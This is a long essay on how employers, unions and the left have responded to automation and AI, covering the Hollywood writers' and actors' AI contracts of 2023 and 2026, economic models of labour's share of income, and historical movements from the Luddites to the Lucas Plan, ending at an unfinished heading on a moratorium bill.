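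Fast-food chains such as Wendy's and White Castle tried AI at drive-through windows when workers were scarce and could get higher pay. The chains were in a similar position to California's tomato growers, although the restaurants could still have found staff by paying more. Amazon has fought union campaigns in its warehouses, so it might want automation to gain control over workers, but the internal documents that The New York Times described in October 2025 were about costs. Amazon's automation team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans by 2027 and to save about 30 cents on each item. Amazon replied that the documents gave an incomplete picture.

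The clearest use of AI against a strike came at Boston University in 2024. When graduate students stopped teaching, a dean suggested that professors could use tools such as ChatGPT to give feedback on assignments or run discussions. After protests, the university denied that it planned to replace teaching assistants with AI. It had not bought AI to break the strike. But unlike McCormick, who had to wait months for his moulding machines, a university can turn to a chatbot on the first day of a walkout.

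Employers can also use AI to control workers without replacing them. Trucking companies have used it mainly to watch drivers. Aware analyses employees' messages for Walmart, Starbucks and other companies. New Labor Forum suggests that this could help an employer stop workers from organising, but gives no example. Monitoring saves no wages directly, so it could be better evidence of a control motive than a chatbot that answers calls. However, employers may also monitor workers to prevent accidents or leaks, or to get more work out of each hour.

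Programmers rarely belong to unions, but in 2021 they could win large pay rises by threatening to leave, a kind of bargaining power that a count of strikes can miss. An employer who resented this could want AI for the same reason that mill owners wanted the self-acting mule. So far, there is little sign in the payroll data that employers have used AI to push pay down, because base pay has not adjusted as employment has. A researcher looking for a control motive at software companies would need the companies' private messages.

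### Resnikoff on automation and worse jobs

The labour historian Jason Resnikoff argues that employers use talk of automation to make jobs worse more often than they use machines to abolish them. His *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, in New Labor Forum, traces the word to a Ford vice president who coined it after the Second World War. Ford was retooling its factories in ways that weakened the unions and made the work harder. Calling this automation let Ford present its own decisions as the natural course of industry, which nobody could bargain over.

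Office computers are one of Resnikoff's main examples. From the 1950s, employers bought them to cut clerical payrolls. They replaced skilled secretaries and clerks with poorly paid women who punched cards for the computers, and ended up with more clerical workers in more monotonous jobs. Resnikoff also describes work credited to AI that people were doing. Workers in the Philippines processed more than 70% of the orders taken by one supposedly AI-driven drive-through system. French supermarkets that boasted of using AI to catch shoplifters relied on people in Madagascar, who watched the cameras for 90 to 100 euros a month.

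Sternberger's experience at Yale fits his argument, since she kept her job but lost the skilled half of it. Layoffs that employers blame on AI but make for other reasons also fit it, because workers are less likely to contest a decision if they think technology made it inevitable. But the union at Yale complains that jobs have been lost as well as made worse.

The American payroll data fit deskilling less well, because deskilling should lead employers to hire more beginners, not fewer. Experienced workers' jobs may still have become faster or duller, which payroll records don't measure. The hidden workers in Manila and Madagascar are evidence of what AI could not do when Resnikoff wrote, about two years earlier, and an employer who needed such workers then may no longer need them.

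### A machine for every job

Earlier machines always left employers needing people for other tasks, such as minding the spinning mule or sorting tomatoes, and cheaper goods created work elsewhere. AI has also created some work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, although that work will end when the buildings are finished.

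Lower prices may create fewer jobs this time, at least at first. Genre and Parpais report a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but they did not expect their selling prices to fall much. If they are right, their customers will have little reason to buy more.

General substitution would remove the other route back to work, because machines could do the new tasks as well. In the simplest model, machine work and human work are perfectly interchangeable. Let H be the units of human work and M the units of machine work, and let output depend only on the total, H + M. Every unit earns the same, so labour's share of income is

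labour share = H / (H + M)

With 100 units each of human and machine work, workers receive 50%. If owners add machines until there are 900 units of machine work, workers receive 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

In this version workers still receive 100, so they are no poorer than before, but owners take all of the growth in output from 200 to 1,000. Wages fall if production also needs something scarce, such as land or energy. Suppose output rises only with the square root of total work, and the owners of the scarce resource receive half of all income. Increasing work from 200 to 1,000 units then raises output about 2.2 times, but pay per unit of work falls by 55%, and labour's share of income falls from 25% to 5%.

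A wage also can't stay above the cost of a machine that does the job equally well. If an accountant charges $60 an hour and an AI system does identical work for $6, clients who care only about the work will pay the accountant no more than $6. When a machine takes over one trade, workers in that trade can look for another. But if AI could do every job, retraining would not help, because the accountant would face the same competition everywhere.

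Strikes would lose most of their force. A few mule spinners could stop a whole mill, but in the model with 900 units of machine work, a strike by every worker in the economy would cut output by only a tenth. Owners could make up the loss by adding machines.

### Trammell and Patel on capital

If wages supply only a small part of income, the distribution of income depends mainly on who owns the machines. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss this in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim, in a 2013 book, that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will be right about the future.

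In the past, owners needed workers to make use of their capital. A workshop with 100 carpenters and 100 hammers gains little from another 100 hammers, so returns fall as owners accumulate capital, while the carpenters become more valuable. This limits how much richer owners can become than workers. If a machine can also do the carpenter's job, another machine is as useful as another carpenter with a hammer, and owners can keep investing without running short of workers.

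Small differences in saving would then lead to very large differences in wealth. Suppose one family has 100 times the wealth of another and both earn 5% a year. If the richer family saves 80% of this income and the poorer one 20%, their fortunes grow by 4% and 1% a year. After 50 years, the richer family has about 430 times as much as the poorer one. In the past the poorer family could catch up through wages, but under full automation it could not. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest when the change came, or to their heirs, unless governments levied a steeply progressive tax on capital worldwide.

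### Replies

Some critics doubt that machines will ever replace workers in every job, because people may prefer a human nurse, priest or singer even if a machine is as good. If everyone spent 20% of their income on work that only a person could provide, labour's share of income could not fall below 20%, however many machines there were. But if owners had most of the income, they would be the main customers, and workers would depend on the owners' tastes.

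The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, suggested that managers might keep employees whose work AI could do so that they have people to boss around or someone to share the blame. This may well delay layoffs, but it would protect jobs less well over several decades, since a rival without the extra staff could charge lower prices.

Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If a product needs 100 tasks and machines do 99 of them for free, people still have to do the last one, and their pay may rise because everything else depends on that task. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which AI shrinks the meat while the bun of checking and supervision grows. This describes much office work in 2026, but it is an objection to the premise of Trammell and Patel's argument and does not show that the conclusion is wrong. If machines learn to do the checking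 too, the bottleneck disappears. Acemoglu's co-author Pascual Restrepo argued in 2025 that wages would then depend on the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

Computing power may remain scarce for a long time, and the economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that this could keep wages high even if AI became better than people at everything. Suppose an hour of machine time can earn $500 in drug research or $60 in accounting. Its owner will choose the research and leave the accounts to a person. New demand for machine time would also help the accountant by keeping machines busy elsewhere. This protection lasts only while machines are scarce. Once owners have enough machines to do all the research that pays $500, they will turn to work that pays less, and eventually to the accounts.

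Redistribution could make up for lost wages without keeping anyone in a job. In the model with 900 units of machine income, a tax of one third would raise 300. Workers who earned 100 and received all of the tax would have 400, four times as much as before automation. But a tax may also discourage investment, and a country that imposed it alone could lose machines to its neighbours, which is why Trammell and Patel want it to apply worldwide. The West Coast dockers got a share of the gains because they could close the ports. People whose work nobody needed would have no leverage from striking, so they would have to win the tax through elections and then defend it.

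## Writers, actors and other workers who bargained over AI

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, while the studios still needed them to make films. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) walked out on 2 May, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its members could return to work on 27 September, according to DLA Piper (2023), after 148 days. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck on 14 July and stayed out for 118 days. Both unions also wanted more money from streaming, so AI was not the only reason the strikes lasted so long. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios thought it was too early to bargain over AI and preferred to wait until 2026.

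### What writers and actors feared

Henerson (2026) recalls in the guild's magazine that studios were already giving more work to fewer writers. AI looked like a way to take this further. Snow (2026) writes in *Hollywood's AI war cools off* that the studios wanted the right to use models to write drafts and edit human scripts.

Studios could use AI to cut writers' pay even if the AI wrote badly. Studios pay more for a new screenplay than for a rewrite. Suppose a screenplay costs $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000. A studio could generate a bad draft, hire a writer to fix it and call the job a rewrite. It would save $60,000 even if the writer replaced nearly every line. The writer might also lose the main credit and, with it, some of the residuals, which are payments that writers and actors receive when a studio reuses their work.

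Actors feared competing with digital copies of themselves. According to Snow, studios wanted to scan background actors and reuse their likenesses indefinitely. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator said the studios had offered background actors one day's pay for this. The studios denied it and said they had proposed using each likeness only in the film that had employed the actor.

### The writers' contract

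The writers' contract removed most of the saving from AI drafts. Under Article 72 of the agreement (WGA, 2023), AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer". A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite must disclose that AI produced it and pay the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a supplement for writers who start without assigned material. The AI draft cannot reduce the writer's credit. In one example, the studio would have to pay at least $100,000, so the draft would save it nothing on that writer.

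A studio can't require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write scripts, though it can require a plagiarism checker. Writers can use AI if the studio agrees, and the result still counts as their own work.

Under Article 72, studios can generate as many AI drafts as they like, and nothing in it expressly stops them from filming an AI script without hiring a writer. American copyright law discourages this, because it protects only human authorship. Studios can also train AI on scripts they own, although the guild reserved the right to challenge this on behalf of writers who had kept some rights in their work.

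The article also sets terms for writing jobs but doesn't require anyone to offer them. By the guild's count, television writing jobs fell by about 42% in the 2023–24 season, when the strikes halted production and studios ordered fewer shows. Staffing rules that don't mention AI may protect more jobs. On many series, a studio must employ at least two writers besides the head writer during filming, and the contract published by WGA (2026) extends this rule to more streaming and pay-television shows. The studio would have to employ both writers even if AI could revise scripts on set.

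### The actors' contract

The agreement that SAG-AFTRA (2023) published sets different terms depending on whose likeness a studio uses and how it made the copy.

| What the studio uses | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A replica made with the actor's participation, in the film that employs them | The actor's, with some exceptions | The actor's daily rate for the days they would have worked, with some exceptions |
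| The same replica in another film | The actor's, usually given later and separately | Negotiated, usually with the minimum day rate as a floor |
| A replica of an actor whom the film does not employ | The actor's, except for uses such as satire | Negotiated, with no minimum |
| A "synthetic performer" who resembles no identifiable person | None, but the studio must notify the union | Negotiated with the union, "if any" |

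Studios have little wage motive to use a replica because they must still pay the actor's daily rate for the work it replaces. If an actor earns $1,200 for one day's filming and the studio then uses a replica in scenes that would have taken four more days, the studio owes the actor another $4,800. It may save time on set, but it pays for the technology as well as the actor.

The exceptions are wide, however. A studio needs no consent if the footage remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". It owes nothing extra if the actor's fee would already have covered the work. For example, an actor with a major role in an hour-long television programme might work for three days and have a replica do the equivalent of three more for the same fee. The rules on extras do not apply to "tiling", in which an editor copies a group of extras to fill out a crowd. The union did get its terms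 extended from 57 to 85 extras a day on each film.

The right to refuse digital replication does little for an actor who needs the work. One dissenting SAG-AFTRA member said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) that the consent rule amounted to coercion, because actors who wanted work had to let studios replicate them. In a March 2024 bulletin to members, SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that a producer could decline to hire someone who withheld consent. Unlike stars, extras usually can't insist on better terms, so the payment rules probably matter more to them than the right to refuse.

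### The 2026 renegotiations

By 2026 AI could write far better than it had in 2023, but the writers won only one new AI clause. A studio must tell the guild if it sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial AI system on writers' scripts. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, "if any". The clause does not cover a studio that trains its own system.

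The WGA needed money for its health fund that year, and it told members that it had accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three to get higher contributions. It expected these to bring in an extra $321 million, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The actors also agreed to four years. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026), the studios proposed the longer term for stability, and the union accepted only after they had made it worthwhile. Like the West Coast dock employers in 1960, the studios were paying partly for fewer strikes.

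The actors won more on AI. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists these changes among others:

- Replicas made from ordinary footage, without a scan, have the same protection as scanned ones.
- When a studio alters a performance without consent, it can rely only on a script the actor had by the last day of filming the scene.
- From July 2027, new productions need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica.
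- Actors whose replicas appear in films that did not employ them get at least the minimum day rate, and residuals where a live performance would have earned them.
- During a strike, studios cannot use a replica for work that needs the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do.

The strike rule directly addresses the control motive. Without it, a studio might have completed a film with replicas of striking actors. Video-game actors had won a similar protection in 2025, after a strike of more than ten months.

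The union had less success with synthetic performers. Before the talks, people expected it to ask for a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, under which a studio that used a synthetic performer would have paid a union fund what a human actor would have earned. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the tax was a non-starter because studios were not yet using synthetic performers and disliked making rules for hypothetical technology.

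The studios agreed instead that they did not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film. The synthetic performer must add this value over both a real actor in person and a replica of one. The contract does not define the phrase, so an arbitrator may have to. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and thinks the delay and uncertainty will discourage producers from using synthetic performers.

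Whether a studio is deterred from replacing an actor with a synthetic performer depends mostly on the damages it could face. Suppose the actor would cost $20,000, the synthetic performer costs $5,000, and the studio has a 50% chance of losing in arbitration. If the arbitrator could award only the actor's pay, the expected cost of using the synthetic performer would be $15,000, still less than hiring the actor. If the award could be $40,000, the expected cost would rise to $25,000, and the studio would save money by hiring the actor. The 2026 contract lets the union seek more than the actor's lost pay, but does not guarantee that an arbitrator will award it.

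More than 91% of the actors who voted approved the deal, although turnout was about 19%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Critics in the union thought a four-year contract was too long when AI was changing so quickly. If the clause on synthetic performers fails, the union can't strike over it until the contract expires in June 2030.

### Enforcement since 2023

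There is little public evidence of how well the 2023 clauses have worked. The studios share their plans for AI with the unions in confidential meetings, and a writer may not know that a producer's outline came from a chatbot. In *Know Your Rights*, the WGA asks members to report any AI they encounter at work. The rules on synthetic performers have probably had little testing, since the studios still described the use of such performers as hypothetical in 2026.

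The actors' revisions show where the union saw loopholes, but they don't prove that anyone had used them. For instance, a studio could have argued that an altered scene was still "as scripted" because someone had since rewritten the script.

The best-known complaint arose under a different contract. In 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, a company that hires actors for the game *Fortnite*, over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice. The family of James Earl Jones, the original actor, had approved it, but such consent does not protect other actors who would otherwise have played the part. The union objected that the company had replaced work they could have done without first bargaining over the change.

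### Hotels, a newsroom and a car factory

In November 2023 the Culinary Union, the Las Vegas branch of the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE, threatened to strike days before the city hosted a Formula One race. It wanted higher pay and protection against technology that could replace its members. The largest casino companies settled without a strike, agreeing to give six months' notice of new technology and to pay workers who lost their jobs to it $2,000 for each year of service.

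A worker with ten years' service would get $20,000. Las Vegas hotel workers then earned about $26 an hour including benefits, or $54,000 a year, so the employer would recover the payment in under five months, before counting the cost of the machine. The payment would help the worker but would seldom persuade an employer to keep the job.

Politico's contract with its journalists required human oversight of AI used to gather news and 60 days' notice of AI that would substantially affect their work. Politico nevertheless published AI-generated live summaries of political events and offered subscribers AI-generated reports. The journalists' union took the company to arbitration, and in November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. The journalists had an advantage over screenwriters because any reader could see the AI text.

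Hyundai's South Korean union made the most sweeping demand. In January 2026, after the company announced plans to use humanoid robots in its factories, the union said it would not allow a single one into the workplace without an agreement. The union can stop Hyundai's Korean plants, so its demand has some force there. But Hyundai planned to use the robots first at its factory in the US state of Georgia, where the union has no members. A veto in Korea could give the company another reason to move production abroad.

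### What a union can do

A union can refuse a technology if the employer can't use it somewhere else. Fleet Street's printers kept computers from replacing them for years, but lost once News International had another plant and another workforce. Screenwriters have a narrower right to refuse, and studios have less reason to fight it because a writer who won't use ChatGPT still delivers a script.

Restrictions work best when workers can see a breach. East Coast dockers can count the operators on a terminal's new cranes, and Politico's journalists could read the AI summaries. Writers can't see most of what happens before a project reaches them, so a minimum number of writers on a show is easier to enforce than a rule about how studios develop ideas.

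Charging employers for the technology protects jobs only if the charge is close to the wage. The casino worker's $20,000, if spread over ten years, would add $2,000 a year to the cost of a machine that saves $54,000 in pay. The charge for an actor's replica can equal the actor's full daily rate each time a studio uses it. The studios accepted this charge for replicas but refused it for synthetic performers, which they could use in place of actors without paying any actor a fee.

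Unions can also help decide how their members use AI. According to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, the directors' 2026 contract strengthens their authority over AI-generated footage and makes employers pay for a programme to teach directors new skills. Directors are well placed to ask for this because studios already rely on their judgement of every shot. It's too early to know whether the programme will keep them in work. General Electric's machine operators at Lynn also had a say in how they used new machines, but the company was able to take it away when the experiment ended.

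Timing seems to matter for all these approaches. The writers won their main protections in 2023, when AI could not have replaced them and the studios were giving up something they did not yet need. They won much less in 2026, but that year they were also bargaining for their health fund and did not strike.

Most workers exposed to AI can't use any of these approaches because they have no union contract. A customer service agent or junior programmer who objects to AI can usually only complain or leave. Legislation can give workers outside unions some protection, as a 2024 California law did for performers. It applies to contract clauses that let a digital replica do work the performer would have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The law does not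 cover an office worker whose employer replaces them with software that doesn't copy anyone's face or voice.

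## How labour movements answered machines before AI

Hollywood's writers and actors bargained over how studios could use AI and did not try to ban it. Earlier workers smashed machines, tried to own them, accepted them in exchange for concessions, or proposed building different ones. The left (here, trade unions, socialist parties and the writers aligned with them) has never agreed on which of these responses is right.

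### The Luddites

The Luddites named themselves after Ned Ludd, who was said to have destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. The name now means someone who dislikes new technology, but the first Luddites worked on a kind of machine about two hundred years old. They were knitters in the villages around Nottingham, and many rented their frames from the merchants who employed them. In February 1811, according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, knitters at Arnold removed wires from the frames and left them in local churches. They would return the wires if employers paid fair prices and hired only people who had served an apprenticeship. The employers refused, and in March the knitters smashed about 60 frames in one night.

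The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". He explained in *The machine breakers* (1952) that the knitters were poor, had no strike fund and worked in scattered cottages, so an employer could easily replace a striker. Breaking the frames prevented replacements from using them. In 1814 Nottingham's town clerk reported that knitters were striking against a firm whose workers mostly owned their frames. He thought that destroying frames was perhaps the most effective tactic against firms that rented them out. The knitters seem to have chosen whichever method would hurt a particular employer.

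This explanation works less well further north, where workers attacked machines that threatened to replace them. Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears, broke shearing frames, and crowds in Lancashire broke power looms. Hobsbawm argued that even workers like these were defending their jobs and standing, and did not oppose technology in general. In 1778–80, for example, Lancashire rioters had spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

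The Luddites won some concessions. Nottingham employers agreed to raise piece rates in March 1811, though many later broke such agreements. Around Leeds, most shearing frames outside the largest mills were out of use within a fortnight. But soldiers helped defend one large mill against an attack, the government sent 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Frame-breaking worked best against small employers with little protection, and it couldn't stop a competitor in another county from using the same machine.

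### The Swing riots

In the summer of 1830, farm labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. The riots spread across southern and eastern England, and farmers received threatening letters signed "Swing". Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers.

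Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They used farm surveys and newspaper advertisements to locate machines, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

Parishes with machines might have been more rebellious anyway, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil therefore had more machines, for a reason unrelated to the labourers' anger. These parishes had not been more riotous than others before 1830, but they were during the Swing riots.

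With this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure is hard to believe literally, but the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in advertisements for machines. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. Farmers may also have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make the estimate from the simple comparison too low.

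The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes close to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep animals. Many of the machines were not new. Griffin notes that labourers in West Sussex attacked them nearly 40 years after a farm there had installed the first one. When other work ran out, labourers attacked machines they had previously tolerated.

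The rioters' wage gains soon disappeared, but in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the 1840s. Hobsbawm thought this was probably the most successful machine-breaking, though he could not tell how much of that success was due to the labourers. Some farmers had put their machines outside for the crowd to destroy. William Cobbett, a radical journalist, argued that the machines did not pay, since men who lost their threshing work would only be given useless tasks on half rations. Farmers also helped fund poor relief through local taxes, so replacing a labourer saved them less than his full wage.

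The labourers paid heavily for this delay. By the count Griffin cites, the courts imprisoned 644 people, transported 505 to Australia and executed 19.

### Marx's advice

In *Capital*, Marx wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the way owners used machines rather than the machines themselves. He thought the Luddites had given the government a pretext for repression. He also considered the power loom the main cause of their movement, which was not true of the Nottingham knitters.

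Marx had a chance to turn this view into policy in 1868, when the International Working Men's Association, a federation of unions and socialist groups, prepared to debate machinery at its Brussels congress. He told its council in *On the Consequences of using Machinery under Capitalism* that machines had lengthened the working day and made owners independent of their workers, but had also produced organised labour. His *Draft Resolution on the Consequences of using Machinery under Capitalism* called machinery a powerful "instrument of despotism and extortion" in the owners' hands, but argued that it also created the material conditions for replacing the wage system.

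The second claim gave socialists a reason to welcome mechanisation. If socialism depended on machines productive enough to provide for everyone with less work, a union that kept those machines out would delay socialism. Machines also brought workers together in factories, where they could organise more easily than in cottages. On this view, workers should accept the machines and fight to own them.

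The congress adopted Marx's text as part of its preamble but added its own proposals. According to the International Working Men's Association's *Resolutions of the Congress of Geneva, 1866, and the Congress of Brussels*, workers could get possession of machinery only through co-operatives and a system of mutual credit. But the English, German and some Swiss delegates abstained when the congress voted to support banks that would lend to workers without profit.

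The congress also declared that unions could already win "some guarantees or compensation" when machines suddenly displaced their members. This was closer to what unions went on to do. Hobsbawm found that from the 1840s, and more generally from the mid-1890s, British unions tried to "capture" new machines by making sure members operated them at union rates. Lancashire's spinners had done this with the self-acting mule. This approach protected the workers who got the new jobs but could do little for those who lost their jobs to the machine.

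Marx's advice also left open whether a change of owner would change the work. The Soviet state took over Russia's factories after the 1917 revolution, and in 1918 Lenin called for Russia to study and teach Frederick Taylor's scientific management. Managers still planned the workers' tasks and set the pace.

### Ford and the United Auto Workers

In May 1949, workers at River Rouge, Ford's complex near Detroit, went on strike because they believed the company was speeding up the assembly line. The Reuther Library puts the number of strikers at over 65,000 across two plants. *Ford Provoked Strike; Reuther Faces Hard Test* (Jason, 1949) reported that the leaders of the United Auto Workers (UAW) had tried to avoid the strike and that Ford had set out to provoke it. The union hoped to confine the dispute to a single building, but Ford dismissed seven more officials of Local 600, the plant's union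 branch, according to *Ford Strikers Bitter; Co. Insists on Speedup* (1949). Both reports appeared in Labor Action, a socialist weekly that sympathised with the strikers. The strike ended later that month, when the two sides sent the dispute to arbitration.

Over the next few years Ford moved much of its engine production to new plants, including one in Cleveland, where machines carried engine blocks automatically from one cutting tool to the next. Rise Up Detroit's *jobs and unemployment* reports that 41 workers could now produce 154 blocks an hour, which had previously taken 117 workers. The workforce at River Rouge fell from 85,000 in 1945 to 54,000 in 1954 and 30,000 in 1960.

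Rise Up Detroit says Ford moved and automated its factories to weaken the workers. The timing only partly supports this, because Ford had set up an automation department in 1947, two years before the strike. Automation also cut the labour needed for an engine block by 65%, which was worth doing for the savings in wages alone. The location of the new plants is better evidence that Ford wanted more control over its workers. River Rouge made so many of Ford's parts that a strike there could stop the whole company, and a second source of engines reduced that risk. But Ford also wanted cheap land for large single-storey factories, which would have been hard to find in Detroit.

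Walter Reuther, the UAW's president, had been a socialist in the 1930s and did not oppose automation. Like the West Coast dockers a few years later, he wanted workers to be paid for accepting it. In 1950 General Motors signed a five-year contract that provided pensions, protected wages against inflation and raised them further each year to give workers a share of higher productivity. Ford agreed to similar terms. In 1955 Ford also promised to top up state unemployment benefit, so that laid-off workers would receive 60% to 65% of their take-home pay for up to 26 weeks.

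These contracts made car workers some of the best-paid factory workers in the world. But they left decisions about machines and new factories to the company, and 26 weeks of benefit was little help to someone whose job had moved to Ohio permanently. Michigan's share of the industry's jobs fell from 56% to 40% during the 1950s. Black workers were especially exposed to these job losses, because River Rouge had long been their largest employer in the Detroit area. A review of Thomas Sugrue's *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* notes that the companies and the union left hiring to plant managers, and that many factories employed almost only white people.

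Local 600 saw the danger early and sued Ford in 1951 for moving work away, but the court dismissed the case. The local also campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, which Reuther opposed. At the new engine plants, a 30-hour week would have raised the number of jobs making engine blocks from 41 to about 55, but 62 of the original 117 workers would still have been without one.

### *News and Letters*

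The bargain also had critics among the workers who kept their jobs. In 1960 the small Detroit newspaper *News and Letters*, edited by the black car worker Charles Denby, published a special issue on automation. Drury Zarin's *AI demands a class struggle response* recounts that the workers who contributed were afraid of losing their jobs and of tighter control by managers. They also resented union leaders for helping companies introduce the machines.

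Some workers had already acted on similar complaints. When the union announced the new unemployment benefits in 1955, thousands of car workers walked out without its approval, many of them over working conditions that the national contract had not settled, such as the speed of the line.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse replied to *News and Letters*, much as Marx might have, that the problem was capitalism's use of technology, not technology itself. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), as Drury Zarin summarises it, Marcuse argued that partial automation made work more exhausting and isolated because people had to fill the gaps between machines. Complete automation, he thought, could free them from this work, but he doubted that a socialist society could simply take over machines designed for capitalism.

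The newspaper *News and Letters* recorded what workers on the shop floor had lost under the union's bargain, but it did not negotiate contracts and had no practical way to keep Ford from moving production. James Boggs, a Chrysler worker from the same circle of Detroit radicals, concluded in 1963 that unions could not solve the problem. He argued that since industry would need fewer and fewer people, everyone should have a right to a living whether or not they worked.

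### The Lucas Plan

In January 1976 workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, proposed changing what the company made. Lucas was cutting jobs, and about half its business was military. A joint committee of union representatives from its different sites had first written to about 180 outside experts and institutions for ideas, but received very few useful replies. The committee then asked the company's employees what they could make with their skills and equipment. Their answers led to about 150 proposals, including heat pumps, wind turbines, kidney machines, a hybrid car engine and a vehicle that could run on both roads and railways.

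The plan also covered how people would work. Mike Cooley, a design engineer at Lucas and one of the plan's leaders, wanted machines that extended a worker's skill instead of storing it in a program. The Lucas workers wanted to choose machines before their employer paid for them, whereas General Electric's machinists had no say in whether the company kept record-playback.

The campaign helped delay some redundancies and inspired similar plans at other companies. But Lucas refused to negotiate over the plan, and the Labour government did not make it. National union officials were wary of a committee that cut across their own organisations. Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1981. The company never manufactured most of the products, so nobody found out whether they would have sold well enough to save the jobs. Heat pumps and hybrid cars later became large industries, though that does not mean Lucas could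 have sold them profitably in 1976.

### Demanding full automation

In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued that the left should demand that machines do as much work as possible, instead of defending jobs. They also called for a shorter working week, a basic income high enough to live on and an end to the belief that people must earn their living through work. The basic income would supplement public services, not replace them.

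Srnicek and Williams expected a basic income to speed up automation, because people who can live without a bad job will demand higher pay to do it. Suppose a cleaner earns £20,000 a year and a machine that could do the job costs £24,000 a year, so the employer keeps the cleaner. If a basic income allows cleaners to turn down anything below £26,000, the employer switches to the machine. Srnicek and Williams welcomed this effect, which most unions had tried to prevent, because the cleaner would still have an income after losing the job.

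Srnicek and Williams's proposal would give displaced workers more than Ford's 26 weeks of benefit, whether or not they belonged to a union. It also goes further than Marx, who offered workers little until they owned the machines. The book drew wide attention on the left, but no country has adopted its programme. Srnicek and Williams accepted that people might not want machines to do some work, such as caring for children, and that winning the rest could take decades of political organising. In the meantime, a union that followed their advice would have to give up jobs it could still defend in exchange for an income that no government had yet agreed to pay.

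## Why the left has, and has not, organised against AI

AI companies now promise something close to the full automation that Srnicek and Williams wanted the left to demand, but few people on the left have welcomed it. The left's politicians, unions and writers have reacted very differently. Senator Bernie Sanders has campaigned to halt construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, while construction unions have campaigned for it to continue. Some of the left's best-known writers on technology have argued that AI is mostly a swindle.

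### Sanders and the 97 million jobs

*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Sanders's minority staff on the Senate's health and labour committee, estimated that AI and other automation could replace 97 million American jobs, or roughly six in ten, within ten years.

The staff produced this figure by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether machines could do each of 15,638 tasks from a government database covering 774 occupations. The possible ratings were fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all. The staff gave core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones and turned the ratings into a percentage for each occupation. They then assumed that employers would cut that percentage of the occupation's jobs.

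Suppose, for illustration, that a fully automated task scores 1, a partly automated one 0.5 and any other 0. An occupation has three core tasks that score 1, 0.5 and 0, and two supplementary tasks that both score 1. Its total is

(2 × 1.5 + 2) / 8 = 62.5%

If 100,000 people did this work, the method would count 62,500 jobs as lost.

The method ignores how long each task takes, so a core task that takes five minutes a day counts as much as one that takes all afternoon. It also leaves out cost. A robot that can clean an office may be more expensive than the cleaner, and customers may buy more of a service if it gets cheaper. GPT-4.1's ratings weren't based on any special information about what robots will be able to do in 2035, yet the total includes 61% of janitors and 40% of registered nurses. A newer model might rate more tasks as automatable without solving any of these problems. The staff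 wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen". Their figure is a rough guess at how much work machines might be able to do, not a forecast of layoffs.

The report is more useful as a guide to what Sanders wanted in 2025. Its proposals were a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and laws giving workers at least 20% of large companies' stock and 45% of the seats on their boards. None of these measures would have stopped anyone from building AI.

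### The moratorium bill

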